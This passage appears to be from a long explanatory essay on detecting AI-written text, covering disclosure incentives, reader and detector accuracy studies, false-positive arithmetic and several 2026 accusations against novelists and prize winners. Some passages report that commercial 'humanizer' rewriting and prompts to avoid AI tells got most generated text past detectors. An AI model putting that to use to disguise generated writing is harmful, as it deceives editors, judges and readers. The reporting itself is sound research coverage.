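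He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, about the share expected if policies made no difference. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

The American Association for Cancer Research banned AI in peer review at its journals in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale scanned reviewers' comments from before and after the ban. AI text fell in the following quarter, then began rising again at its earlier pace. The counts were only a few dozen a quarter, so the fall may have been chance.

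A rule can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*, which forbids AI in the writing process. He said he had not known about the rule (Saunders, 2026, *No One Has Run the AI Studies*). Novelists have had clearer notice, since Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses AI detection (Friedman, 2026, *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*).

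### Why so few people admit it

Detection would be unnecessary if people disclosed their AI use. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform, such as a video site, that requires creators to label AI work and penalises those it catches hiding it. Each creator can work by hand, use AI and hide it, or use AI and disclose it. In the model, the best choice depends mostly on how much the creator's audience minds AI.

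In a simplified example, handmade work earns 100 and costs 70, for a gain of 30. AI work of equal quality costs 20. It also earns 100 if nobody knows AI was used, but an audience that dislikes AI pays less for it when it is labeled. The platform catches 60% of hidden AI work. Creators who are caught earn a fifth less than if they had labeled the work, because the audience resents the concealment, and they also pay a penalty of 10.

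| What the audience pays for labelled AI work | Gain from working by hand | Gain from hiding AI | Gain from disclosing AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 24 | 0 | Work by hand |
| 40 | 30 | 33 | 20 | Hide AI |
| 60 | 30 | 43 | 40 | Hide AI |
| 80 | 30 | 52 | 60 | Disclose AI |

Creators hide their AI use when their audience moderately dislikes it. Raising the penalty to 30 stops both creators who were hiding it. The one whose audience pays 40 for labelled work goes back to working by hand, and the one whose audience pays 60 discloses.

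Deterrence depends on a high chance of detection. If the platform caught only one in six cases of hidden AI use, as the ICML check may have done, hiding it would earn writers the most even with the penalty at 30, unless the audience paid more than about 90 for work labelled as using AI. Few literary readers are likely to pay that much.

Platforms may not want to enforce disclosure. Wu and colleagues find that requiring it raises a platform's profit only when AI work is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. When AI work is very good, the platform profits most by setting the penalty for nondisclosure at zero, because labels put viewers off work they would otherwise enjoy. Creators as a group earn less under a disclosure rule. The model assumes that people wrongly flagged can clear their names at no cost, so it leaves out the harm that most worries honest writers.

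SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026) describes an experiment by Carnevale, Benegal and Vincent that suggests audiences punish creators for disclosing AI use. Admitting AI use damaged the reputations of both an Oscar-winning composer and a first-year music student. Creators who stated that they had not used AI were no better off than those who said nothing. If that holds for writers too, those who don't use AI gain nothing by saying so, and those who do have good reason to keep quiet.

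The painter Luke Stoffel writes in *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist* (2026) that agents and publishers "vanish" once he explains how he used AI to write his memoir. He is dyslexic and could not afford an editor, so he used AI as a copy editor and a partner for trying out ideas. In his view, penalising writers more for disclosing AI use than for hiding it does not reduce that use and only leads to "less honesty".

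Stoffel's own experience is more mixed than that. Three judges who knew about the AI gave the book a Benjamin Franklin Award, and Kirkus, a book-review magazine, praised its humour. Agents turn down most memoirs, so some may have rejected his for reasons other than AI. He also acknowledges that he has a book to sell, and a reputation for candour about AI helps to sell it. Still, his account fits the model, in which disclosure is worthwhile when judges barely mind AI but not when agents expect a hostile public.

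Scientists behave much as the model predicts. The cancer research association requires authors to disclose AI use, yet under a quarter of them did so, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. The machine-learning conference ICLR has tried to discourage nondisclosure by rejecting papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. This encourages disclosure only if the conference can detect such papers and treats papers with disclosed AI use no worse than the others.

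### Honest writers who change their style

Detection also burdens people who never used AI. The essayist in the first example could write without AI and still have to remove four stock phrases of their own. This lowers the value of that choice from 28 to 20 without any deterrent benefit, because there was no AI use to prevent.

Some features that make people suspect AI use, such as polished sentences and well-placed dashes, are also features of good writing. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that when a detector targets polish, people have a reason to make their prose rougher, which leaves readers with a worse text. Honest writers who do this spend extra effort to make their own work worse.

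Fear of false accusation is common. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that some writers worry a wrong result could cost them their reputation or a job before they can disprove it.

Stoffel wrote a prompt that strips AI-sounding style from his work, including three-part lists and tidy metaphors, even from sentences he wrote by hand. He says he does this because readers now find the style "toxic", not because he fears accusation. A novelist who has never used a chatbot could reasonably decide the same, because a stylistic device stops working as intended if enough readers associate it with AI.

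Nobody appears to have counted how many writers change their style to avoid suspicion or to hide AI use. The arXiv data can't show it, because an honest author who gives up a favourite word and a cheat who deletes it from a generated abstract have the same effect on the totals. Changing style may not protect honest authors much, either. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* stresses that an em dash in a single paper is not a sign that AI wrote it, so removing one helps only with readers who think it is.

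The pressure may also be weaker than it seems online. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, argues that writers' panic online bears little resemblance to what happens at literary agencies and publishing houses.

A watermark test ignores style, so it gives people who write without AI no reason to change how they write. But most agents and editors can't run one. As long as they rely on stylistic detectors and their own sense of what AI writing sounds like, writers who sound like a chatbot will have a reason to change their style.

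## How well readers, editors and software identify AI writing

Readers and stylistic detectors can both identify AI text well or fail badly, depending on who is reading and how the text was made.

### Ordinary readers and poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known experiments in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. They chose five of the less famous poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Whitman, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They then had the model write short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each.

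In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems associated with one poet and judged whether a person or an AI model had written each. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. According to Nature Asia's *AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* (2024), a press notice in Japanese and English, the five poems that readers were least likely to think human were all by real poets.

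In the other experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. As in other experiments that vary labels, they gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-written. But readers who knew nothing about the authors rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well because they were easier to understand. The AI poems' theme and mood are clear on a first reading, which is seldom true of Eliot's work. When readers explained their guesses, they wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. Readers also expected to prefer human poetry, so they took their enjoyment of an easy poem as a sign that a person had written it, and assumed that difficult poems were confusing because a machine had written them.

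The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, disputes that the two sets of poems were hard to tell apart. His rule is to call a poem AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. It is wrong about only six of the human poems, one by Ginsberg and the five Shakespeare sonnets. The readers could have told most of the poems apart if they had known what to look for, but about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less.

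Davis's rule worked well on one set of poems, but it would be a bad way to judge poets, because an editor who used it now would suspect almost anyone who rhymes. When Davis tried it on an anthology of 702 human-written poems, it correctly classified about 85% of them, so it would have called more than a hundred AI-written.

Readers misjudged unsigned poems long before chatbots existed. Davis recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names, and some praised sentimental verse and dismissed a sonnet by John Donne. Porter and Machery's results partly reflect the difficulty that inexperienced readers have long had with demanding poems.

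### Newer models and other languages

Readers do no better than chance, and sometimes worse, at telling newer models' poems from human ones, and they have come to like the AI poems more. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments with GPT-2, an early model, in which readers identified authors correctly between 50% and 66% of the time and generally rated the human poems higher.

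Marklová and colleagues ran an experiment in Czech, which makes up less than 1% of typical training data. They cut 16 published poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza, and did not select or edit the results. Each of 126 readers then judged whether each of 16 stanzas was by the poet or the model, and 45.8% of their answers were correct.

For contemporary free verse, the Czech readers were right only 40.2% of the time, too far below 50% to be guessing. If some readers could tell the two kinds of poem apart but always labelled them the wrong way round, and the rest guessed, the first group would have made about a fifth of the judgements. The same calculation gives about 7% for Porter and Machery's readers. The Czech readers also thought the model's free verse made much more sense than the poets', which fits the explanation that people take clarity as a sign that a human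 wrote the poem.

A literary background did not help the Czech readers, and those who were sure of an answer were no more likely to be right. But only nine of the 126 had an advanced or professional background in poetry, so the study shows little about experts.

For *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 in Hebrew as if it were a student in a poetry workshop, with drafts, criticism and revision. They then showed 50 humanities students and graduates three of its poems and three by established poets. The readers called the human poems human 54% of the time and the AI poems human 52% of the time. With only 150 judgements of each kind of poem, a modest ability to tell them apart could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also chose the AI poems from a larger batch, as someone passing off AI poems as their own would probably do.

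In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to judge whether English poems were by living writers or by one of three openly available models. The participants recognised 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion alone, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

Biswas and colleagues also found a clear difference in vocabulary that no reader of a single poem could see. The human poets used 13,574 different words in a collection of about 105,000 words, while one of the models, Llama 3.3, used only 5,868 in a collection one and a half times as long. A magazine editor who reads a hundred generated submissions may notice repeated images that might seem fresh in a single poem.

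Readers do slightly better with news. In CJR's *The Lede Quiz* (2025), nearly 1,500 people tried to tell the openings of five news stories from ChatGPT's versions and scored about 60% on average.

### What a preference test measures

Many blind tests ask which text people prefer, not which is human, and AI often wins. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a test in which AI beat a professional author. The newsletter writer Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, argues that such results are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. He says people want to prefer human writing, so they choose the passage that sounds human to them. If they wrongly believe that people write smoothly and machines write strangely, they will choose the machine's passage.

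Porter and Machery put the steps in the opposite order, with readers first enjoying an easy poem and then concluding that a person wrote it. The Czech results fit both accounts. Poems that readers believed were human scored 2.3 for liking on a scale from 0 to 4, and poems they believed were AI-written scored 1.0. Marklová and colleagues say they can't tell whether the liking or the belief about authorship came first.

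Porter and Machery's ratings experiment helps to separate the two. Readers' beliefs about the author changed their ratings, so Read's order of events does occur. But readers who were told nothing about authorship still preferred the AI poems. They probably weren't guessing about authorship, since people seldom suspect AI unless somebody raises it, as Zhu and Molnar found with emails. At least some of the preference for AI poems is therefore probably a preference for easier poems.

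Read's argument matters more for quizzes that tell readers half the passages come from a machine, as a recent *New York Times* quiz did. It also implies that the results will change as readers learn that chatbots write smoothly, because they may start to favour awkward prose that seems human. Read points to the contempt that em dashes now attract online.

Poets could gain from such a change, since difficulty would count in their favour, but anyone who wanted an AI poem to pass as human could ask for a difficult one.

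### People who use chatbots every day

Some readers are very good at recognising AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* to judge whether articles of under 1,000 words were written by AI. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote the other half, matching each published article's title and approximate length.

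Four of the freelancers rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five others, who regularly used chatbots for editing, copywriting or similar work, flagged 93% of the same AI articles and only about 4% of the human ones.

The regular users judged 300 articles in all, including some that the model had paraphrased and some that it had written with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI. Their majority vote missed one AI article and flagged none of the 150 human ones as AI, although a true error rate as high as 2% could still produce no errors in 150 tries.

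The judges were less accurate individually than when they voted as a group. Each wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human articles, or nearly 6% on average. One judge missed all 30 of the AI articles written with instructions to avoid detection, because this judge took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. An editor reading alone doesn't have the protection of a vote, and even one as good as the average judge would wrongly suspect about one honest writer in eighteen.

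People who didn't use chatbots were suspicious of any unusual word and of a neutral tone, and many believed that people write more grammatically than machines. Regular chatbot users knew that people make more mistakes, and they knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". One regular user looked for names, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah.

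Careful writers may also aim for a wide vocabulary and a neutral tone, so inexperienced judges are most likely to suspect the people who have taken the most care. Knowing which words are typical of AI writing can mislead judges too. When the regular users wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because the author had used one of those words.

Many of the people who choose what literature to publish may never use AI. Liberal England's *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) relays Malin Hay's argument on the *London Review of Books* blog that literary editors may be the worst equipped to recognise generated text. The reasoning is plausible, but it rests on four freelancers who judged journalism, and nobody in that experiment was a literary editor. The five successful judges were also selected, since Russell and colleagues found one who was nearly perfect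 and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds.

Their articles came from models released in 2024. A judge who learned to look for the names Emily and Sarah would need to learn new signs for current models.

Mixed authorship is even harder to identify. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* reports that people who sorted texts into five degrees of AI involvement, from none to complete, were right 19% of the time, while random guessing would score 20%. They recognised only five of the 30 texts written entirely by people, and took 12 for a mixture and 13 for AI. They recognised three of the 30 texts written entirely by AI.

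### Professional writers as judges

Trained writers recognise weak AI prose by taste, even when nobody asks them who wrote it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all the writers held or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing. Writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers then judged pairs of passages, never their own, without knowing who had written them.

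In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models were given instructions and sample passages. College-educated general readers, judging the same kind of pairs on quality, chose the AI passage between 50% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. These readers barely agreed with one another, which suggests that a single general reader's verdict on a passage means little.

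The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. The writers now preferred the AI passage in 62% of comparisons, and general readers preferred it by a wider margin. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words with it cost about $81.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that some of the passages they had preferred came from a model. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their professional judgement. They wanted publishers and online platforms to require disclosure of AI use.

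The experiment tested only short passages, not whether a novel holds together over hundreds of pages. But agents often decide from a sample, and a poem is shorter than the passages tested. An editor who relies on bad prose to identify AI writing will probably catch someone who typed a request into a chatbot but miss someone who trained a model first.

### What stylistic detectors catch

Russell and colleagues also ran their 300 articles through detection software. Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged three of the 150 human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged one. When the model was instructed to avoid sounding like AI, Pangram still caught 90% of its articles, but GPTZero caught only 47%.

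Stylistic detectors, like watermark tests, need a cut-off, and their error rates depend heavily on where it is set. In *Who Writes What*, Li and Wan (2025) report that Fast-DetectGPT, a free, open-source detector, wrongly flagged 23% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5 but only 1.7% at 0.95. Russell and colleagues tested Binoculars, another free detector, at a setting meant to avoid flagging human writing. It flagged no human articles but missed 60% of the AI ones. Error rates also vary with how well the writer knows English.

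Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful recent test for writers who use AI to polish their work, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 abstracts (summaries of academic papers) in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half were from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then reworded each abstract and also wrote a new one from the paper itself.

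Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the older original abstracts. After Gemini reworded the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the newer ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When the researchers then ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to get it past detectors, more than 96% passed.

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest people who use AI to edit their work run a greater risk of punishment than people who disguise generated text. The comparison holds for detector flags, but the test involved more than light editing. The researchers asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes, so the detectors were right that a model had reworded the text. The results don't contradict Mowshowitz and Greenblatt, who say Pangram rarely flags human text that AI has changed only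 slightly. They do show that writers who ask AI to improve their prose and accept the result should expect a flag.

The humanizer also had drawbacks that the flags don't measure. It made the texts about a quarter longer and reduced the variety of their vocabulary, and the researchers did not check whether the meaning survived. A student might not mind, but someone hoping to sell a short story would have to get the padded version past an editor.

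Pangram also flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI. Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from before chatbots, which suggests that it wasn't simply mistaking theologians' style for AI. AI use probably explains much of the increase, though scholars may also have started to write more like the chatbots they read.

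### Detectors on fiction and poems

Chakrabarty and colleagues' literary passages provide the best independent test on fiction among the studies covered here. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models prompted with instructions and none of the passages by human writers, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. A watermark would probably miss the fine-tuned passages too, because developers fine-tune models through OpenAI's paid service, where the customer decides whether to turn the watermark on.

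| Text tested | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human news and magazine articles | 2% | 1% | Russell and colleagues |
| AI articles, including paraphrased and disguised ones | 98% | 85% | Russell and colleagues |
| Human abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Human abstracts reworded by AI | 64–80% | 38–49% | Karr and colleagues |
| Abstracts written by AI from the paper | 97% | 84–85% | Karr and colleagues |
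| AI versions of abstracts after a humanizer | 2–3% | 4% | Karr and colleagues |
| Literary passages by a model with instructions | 97% | 91% | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| Literary passages by a fine-tuned model | 3% | 0% | Chakrabarty and colleagues |

There is less evidence on poems, which none of the studies in the table included. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier work in which poems were the hardest kind of AI text for software to recognise. *Benchmarking the Detection of LLMs-Generated Modern Chinese Poetry* (2025) reports that existing detectors are unreliable on poems.

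*Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) explains why AI-written classical Chinese poems are especially hard to detect. The poems are very short, their forms fix much of the wording, and poets have shared the same images and allusions for centuries. Detectors rely on differences between how models and people write, and a strict form leaves little room for those differences to appear. The same should apply to haiku and, to a lesser extent, to sonnets. In modern Chinese verse, poems that state their emotions openly are easier to identify, while style is the hardest feature to judge by.

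Poets and editors should therefore give little weight to any detector's score on a single short poem. Free verse that a model wrote with little guidance may be easier to recognise, but none of these studies measured how often a commercial detector would be wrong about it.

### A thousand entries

Human-written texts can make up a large share of those flagged even when a detector has a lower false positive rate than the one in kingcnut's example. Suppose a competition receives 1,000 entries, 50 of them AI-written, and the organisers use a detector that catches 60% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On average, it would flag 30 of the AI entries and 9.5 of the 950 human ones, so about 24% of the flagged entries would be by honest writers. The other 20 AI entries would pass.

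Those rates are realistic. Pangram wrongly flagged three of the 456 human articles and older abstracts in the two studies, or 0.7%. It catches nearly all undisguised AI text but almost none that has gone through a good humanizer, so it would catch about 60% of cheats if two in five used one.

The share of honest writers among the flagged entries depends heavily on how much AI text there is. The table's figures are for a detector that catches 60% of AI text, whatever the amount.

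| Share of entries that are AI-written | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 62% | 89% |
| 5% | 3% | 24% | 61% |
| 20% | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| 50% | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

The same detector can be good enough for an online bookshop full of AI-generated books but unfair in a small poetry competition where nearly everyone writes their own work. An editor who knows only the advertised error rate can't tell how much to trust a flag.

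A watermark test would make far fewer mistakes about unaided writers. Suppose the entries are essays of about 500 words, 30 of the 50 AI entries carry a mark, and the organisers have the right keys. With a cut-off that wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, the test would catch about 25 AI entries and flag about one human entry. With the stricter cut-off of 70 matches in 100, it would catch 16 or 17 AI entries and wrongly flag an unaided writer about once in 26 such competitions.

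The watermark test still misses all the unmarked entries, and if the entries were sonnets, it would catch only about three of the 30 marked ones. But its risk of wrongly flagging an unaided writer is the same for everyone, while a stylistic detector's 1% error rate is an average over the texts tested. A person whose style resembles AI writing may face a much higher risk with every submission.

Running a second stylistic detector helps less than it would if the two made mistakes independently, in which case almost no human text would fail both. Karr and colleagues found that the scores of Pangram and GPTZero both rise when a text contains more long words and more academic vocabulary, so both are likely to wrongly flag some of the same people.

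Testing a book in pieces also raises the risk of wrongly flagging it. Suppose an agent runs each of a novel's 30 chapters through a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human chapters, and rejects the book if any chapter is flagged. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will reject 26% of human novels. In practice, mistakes will cluster in certain writers' books, so the agent will reject fewer novels, but those writers will have several chapters flagged and look more guilty.

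### What gatekeepers say they do

Academic publishing has the most developed rules on AI. The Scholarly Kitchen lists policies from Elsevier, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis, Wiley, COPE, which advises journals on ethics, and STM, a publishers' association. These policies mainly cover what authors may do, so they don't settle how an editor should respond to a high score from a detector.

The machine-learning conference ICML used Pangram to estimate AI use, but rejected papers only on the evidence of its planted phrases, which were far less likely to flag someone wrongly. This is a good model for any organisation that imposes penalties, but planted phrases work only when the suspect has to give a chatbot a document the organisation supplied, and a poetry editor doesn't supply one.

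Trade publishers and literary organisations have said much less about AI detection. Penguin Random House has acknowledged using it, but literary agents and prize juries seem not to have published what detection score they would act on or whether they would tell the writer. Some organisations have had to act without a reliable test. According to PC Gamer, a science-fiction magazine stopped taking submissions after receiving a large number of AI-written stories, and the games store Steam and Amazon's Kindle store rely on creators to report their own use of AI.

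Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions treat a detector's score as weak evidence and weigh it alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation. In the competition above, organisers following this advice would ask roughly 40 entrants, including ten who had done nothing wrong, how they wrote their entries. If the organisers discarded all the flagged entries instead, those ten would lose their chance of the prize and might never learn why.

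Judges could also reduce false flags by reading everything first and testing only a shortlist of 20. A detector with a 1% error rate would then wrongly flag a shortlisted writer in about one competition in five, whereas testing everyone would wrongly flag nine or ten entrants each time. The judges would have to read some generated entries, and a false flag would do a shortlisted writer more harm if it became public. But with so few flagged entries, they would have time to investigate each one before deciding.

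## Novelists, prize winners and poets accused in 2026

In the best-known literary disputes of 2026, outsiders waited until a story or poem had won, then ran it through a stylistic detector, usually Pangram, and published the score. The organisers then had to respond in public. Three novelists lost their publishers. All but one of the accused writers have denied using AI to write the disputed work, and the other has not commented.

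### Mia Ballard and *Shy Girl*

Hachette, one of the largest trade publishers, pulled Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* in March over suspected AI use. Ballard denies using AI and blames an editor.

No test of a finished book could confirm or refute that explanation, because stylistic detectors and watermark tests give the same result whether the author or an editor pasted in a chatbot's rewording. Only the working files could show who did it, starting with the manuscript from before the editor worked on it.

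Any novelist who pays for editing runs the same risk, because the editor may use a chatbot even if the writer never does. According to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*, Ballard's story showed that the perception of AI use matters more than the reality. Publishers probably see it that way, since they can decide a distrusted book isn't worth selling without finding out who used AI.

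### Jerry Falade's two-book deal

Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won a fourteen-way auction for first-time novelist Jerry Falade's *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* and a second book. The deal was reportedly worth between $2 million and $4 million. It collapsed while offers for foreign and film rights were still coming in.

The doubts began with questions from an acquiring editor. Falade's agents say they had asked him about AI before the auction and accepted his assurance that he hadn't used it in writing or editing. They say parts of his account changed when they put the editor's questions to him. Nobody has published the evidence behind those questions, and no detector score for the book is public.

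The agents, not the publisher, ended the deal, though accounts differ. Plagiarism Today quotes their email to publishers, in which they wrote "we are withdrawing the book". Minotaur's deal ended as a result, and Jeff Sneider, the reporter who broke the story, expected that Falade would have to return the advance. The confusion is understandable because a publisher's editor asked the first questions and Falade lost a publisher's contract.

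The agents wrote that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion", but they did not accuse Falade of having AI write the book. Falade strongly denies using AI to write it, though he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used it for research. He also says that nobody asked him about AI, which contradicts the agents' email, and that he never agreed to have the book run through detectors. Neither side has published anything that would settle whether anyone asked him. Falade has hired a lawyer and still intends to publish the book.

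Plagiarism Today considers the agents' withdrawal significant because they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. That is good evidence that they had serious doubts, but much weaker evidence that the doubts were right, because an agent who sells a book that later proves to be AI-written also loses the trust of every editor who bid on it.

Publishers also have a legal reason for caution. In the United States, AI-generated work does not qualify for copyright, so in an extreme case Minotaur could have paid millions for a novel that anybody was free to copy. A company buying exclusive rights therefore has to care who wrote a text, even if Gruber's advice not to care may suit a reader.

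### Jamir Nazir and the Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May the magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had drawn 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian of Indian heritage. The story is about a poor Trinidadian farmer who plots to kill his wife.

*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) traces the accusation that AI had generated Nazir's story to a post on Bluesky. Testers then ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram without asking the writers. Pangram rated Nazir's story and two others as containing at least some AI writing.

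The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first stood by its winners. On 19 May its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the prize had to work on "the principle of trust", that every shortlisted writer had stated that they used no AI, and that the Foundation had checked this with them again. Farook said the Foundation would not use detectors because feeding unpublished work into them raised problems of consent and ownership.

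This is a good reason not to scan thousands of unpublished entries, but it doesn't apply to the five winners, whose stories *Granta* had already put online. Refusing to test them left Pangram's scores as the only test results in circulation.

The Foundation then spent a month reviewing the winning stories. On 22 June, Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation had talked to all the regional winners about how they worked, and had examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, worth £5,000 according to Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026). He said on the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize 2026* (2026) page that his story grew from walking to school past rum shops and listening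 to the cane workers talk.

The Foundation may have been biased, since it was investigating its own prize and had vouched for the writers before it began. Outsiders also have only its summary of the drafts. But its staff saw evidence that the accusers never had. The accusers relied on a score and their impression of the prose.

*Granta* stopped publishing the prize's winners after more than a decade because of the accusation, before anybody had reported a finding. The Foundation's statement clearing the writers already answered a question about this change of policy, so the magazine must have made its decision earlier. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) instead presents the decision as a sign that clearing the writers did not restore confidence in them.

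The dispute also affects writers whom nobody accused. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) page, those who planned to enter this autumn will have to wait until January 2027 for the next competition to open, while the Foundation reviews its rules.

### Thélyson Orélien and *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien, a Quebec author born in Haiti, lost his publisher after it announced it had found evidence of AI use. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), was topping bestseller lists and collecting award nominations when the accusations appeared (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards*). Orélien denied them and said he had started the book in 2017, years before chatbots became common.

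His publishers in Canada and France defended him in September (Stargardter and Cheng, 2026, *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*). The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, the leading French literary award, investigated the novel and dropped it from their longlist (NPR, 2026, *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*).

On 21 October the Quebec publisher Boréal cut ties with Thélyson Orélien. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) quotes its announcement that newly confirmed information pointed to AI in the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured the company he had never used it. Boréal will not reprint the novel or publish anything else by him. Fabris (2026) reports in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* that the publisher relied on traces in the metadata of the novel's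 files.

Orélien still says he wrote the book himself, as RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported the next day. La Télé reports that he has admitted to plagiarism but denies using AI. Boréal did not say in its announcement how much of the novel it thinks AI wrote, and metadata can show that a program handled a file but not which sentences the program produced.

### Simbarashe Kundizeza and the Caine Prize

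The Caine Prize for African Writing honours one short story a year. On 6 October it went to "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a 37-year-old Zimbabwean. In the story, a father quits the civil service and buys exotic fish his family can't afford.

Five days later, *The Atlantic* published the journalist Vauhini Vara's article "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Pangram had rated the whole story AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Vara also wrote that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot".

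Kundizeza denied using AI. He told Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, that the story was entirely his own work and that its characters and setting came from his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. He also rejected the suggestion that the story was suspiciously unlike his earlier work, saying that a writer can change style and improve a great deal in five years.

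Nhlandla Duba, a linguist at the University of Pretoria, defended the story on X because it "sounds human". Like Vara's remark about the narrator, this is one reader's impression, and most readers cannot reliably tell AI writing from human writing by how it sounds.

*The Atlantic* defended its article to NPR by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous Caine winners as entirely human. It argued that, given this contrast, raising the possibility that Pangram was right was in the public interest. The comparison does show that Pangram doesn't routinely flag Caine winners. But if it wrongly flagged one such story in ten, it would still rate 25 in a row as human about 7% of the time. So 25 unflagged stories can't show that the error rate for this kind of fiction is as low as the rate for news articles.

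The prize's review opened on the day the article appeared and lasted a month. The Caine Prize's *Press* page describes interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word documents that Kundizeza had made before the final version. They represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza worked on the story from April to June 2025 and had long exchanges with the poet whose work had inspired it.

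On 11 November the trustees announced that the award stood. They had found "no evidence" that generative AI produced the story, which is a more careful conclusion than the Commonwealth Foundation's statement that its winners had not used AI. The review is also easier to assess, because the organisers said who led it, what kind of expert examined the files and roughly what the files contained.

Kundizeza said he was relieved and called the allegations "not necessary in the first place" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). He kept the prize money, which the Associated Press reports as $10,000 and NPR as $13,000. But he told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram score, and that anyone who disputes such a score seems hostile to technology.

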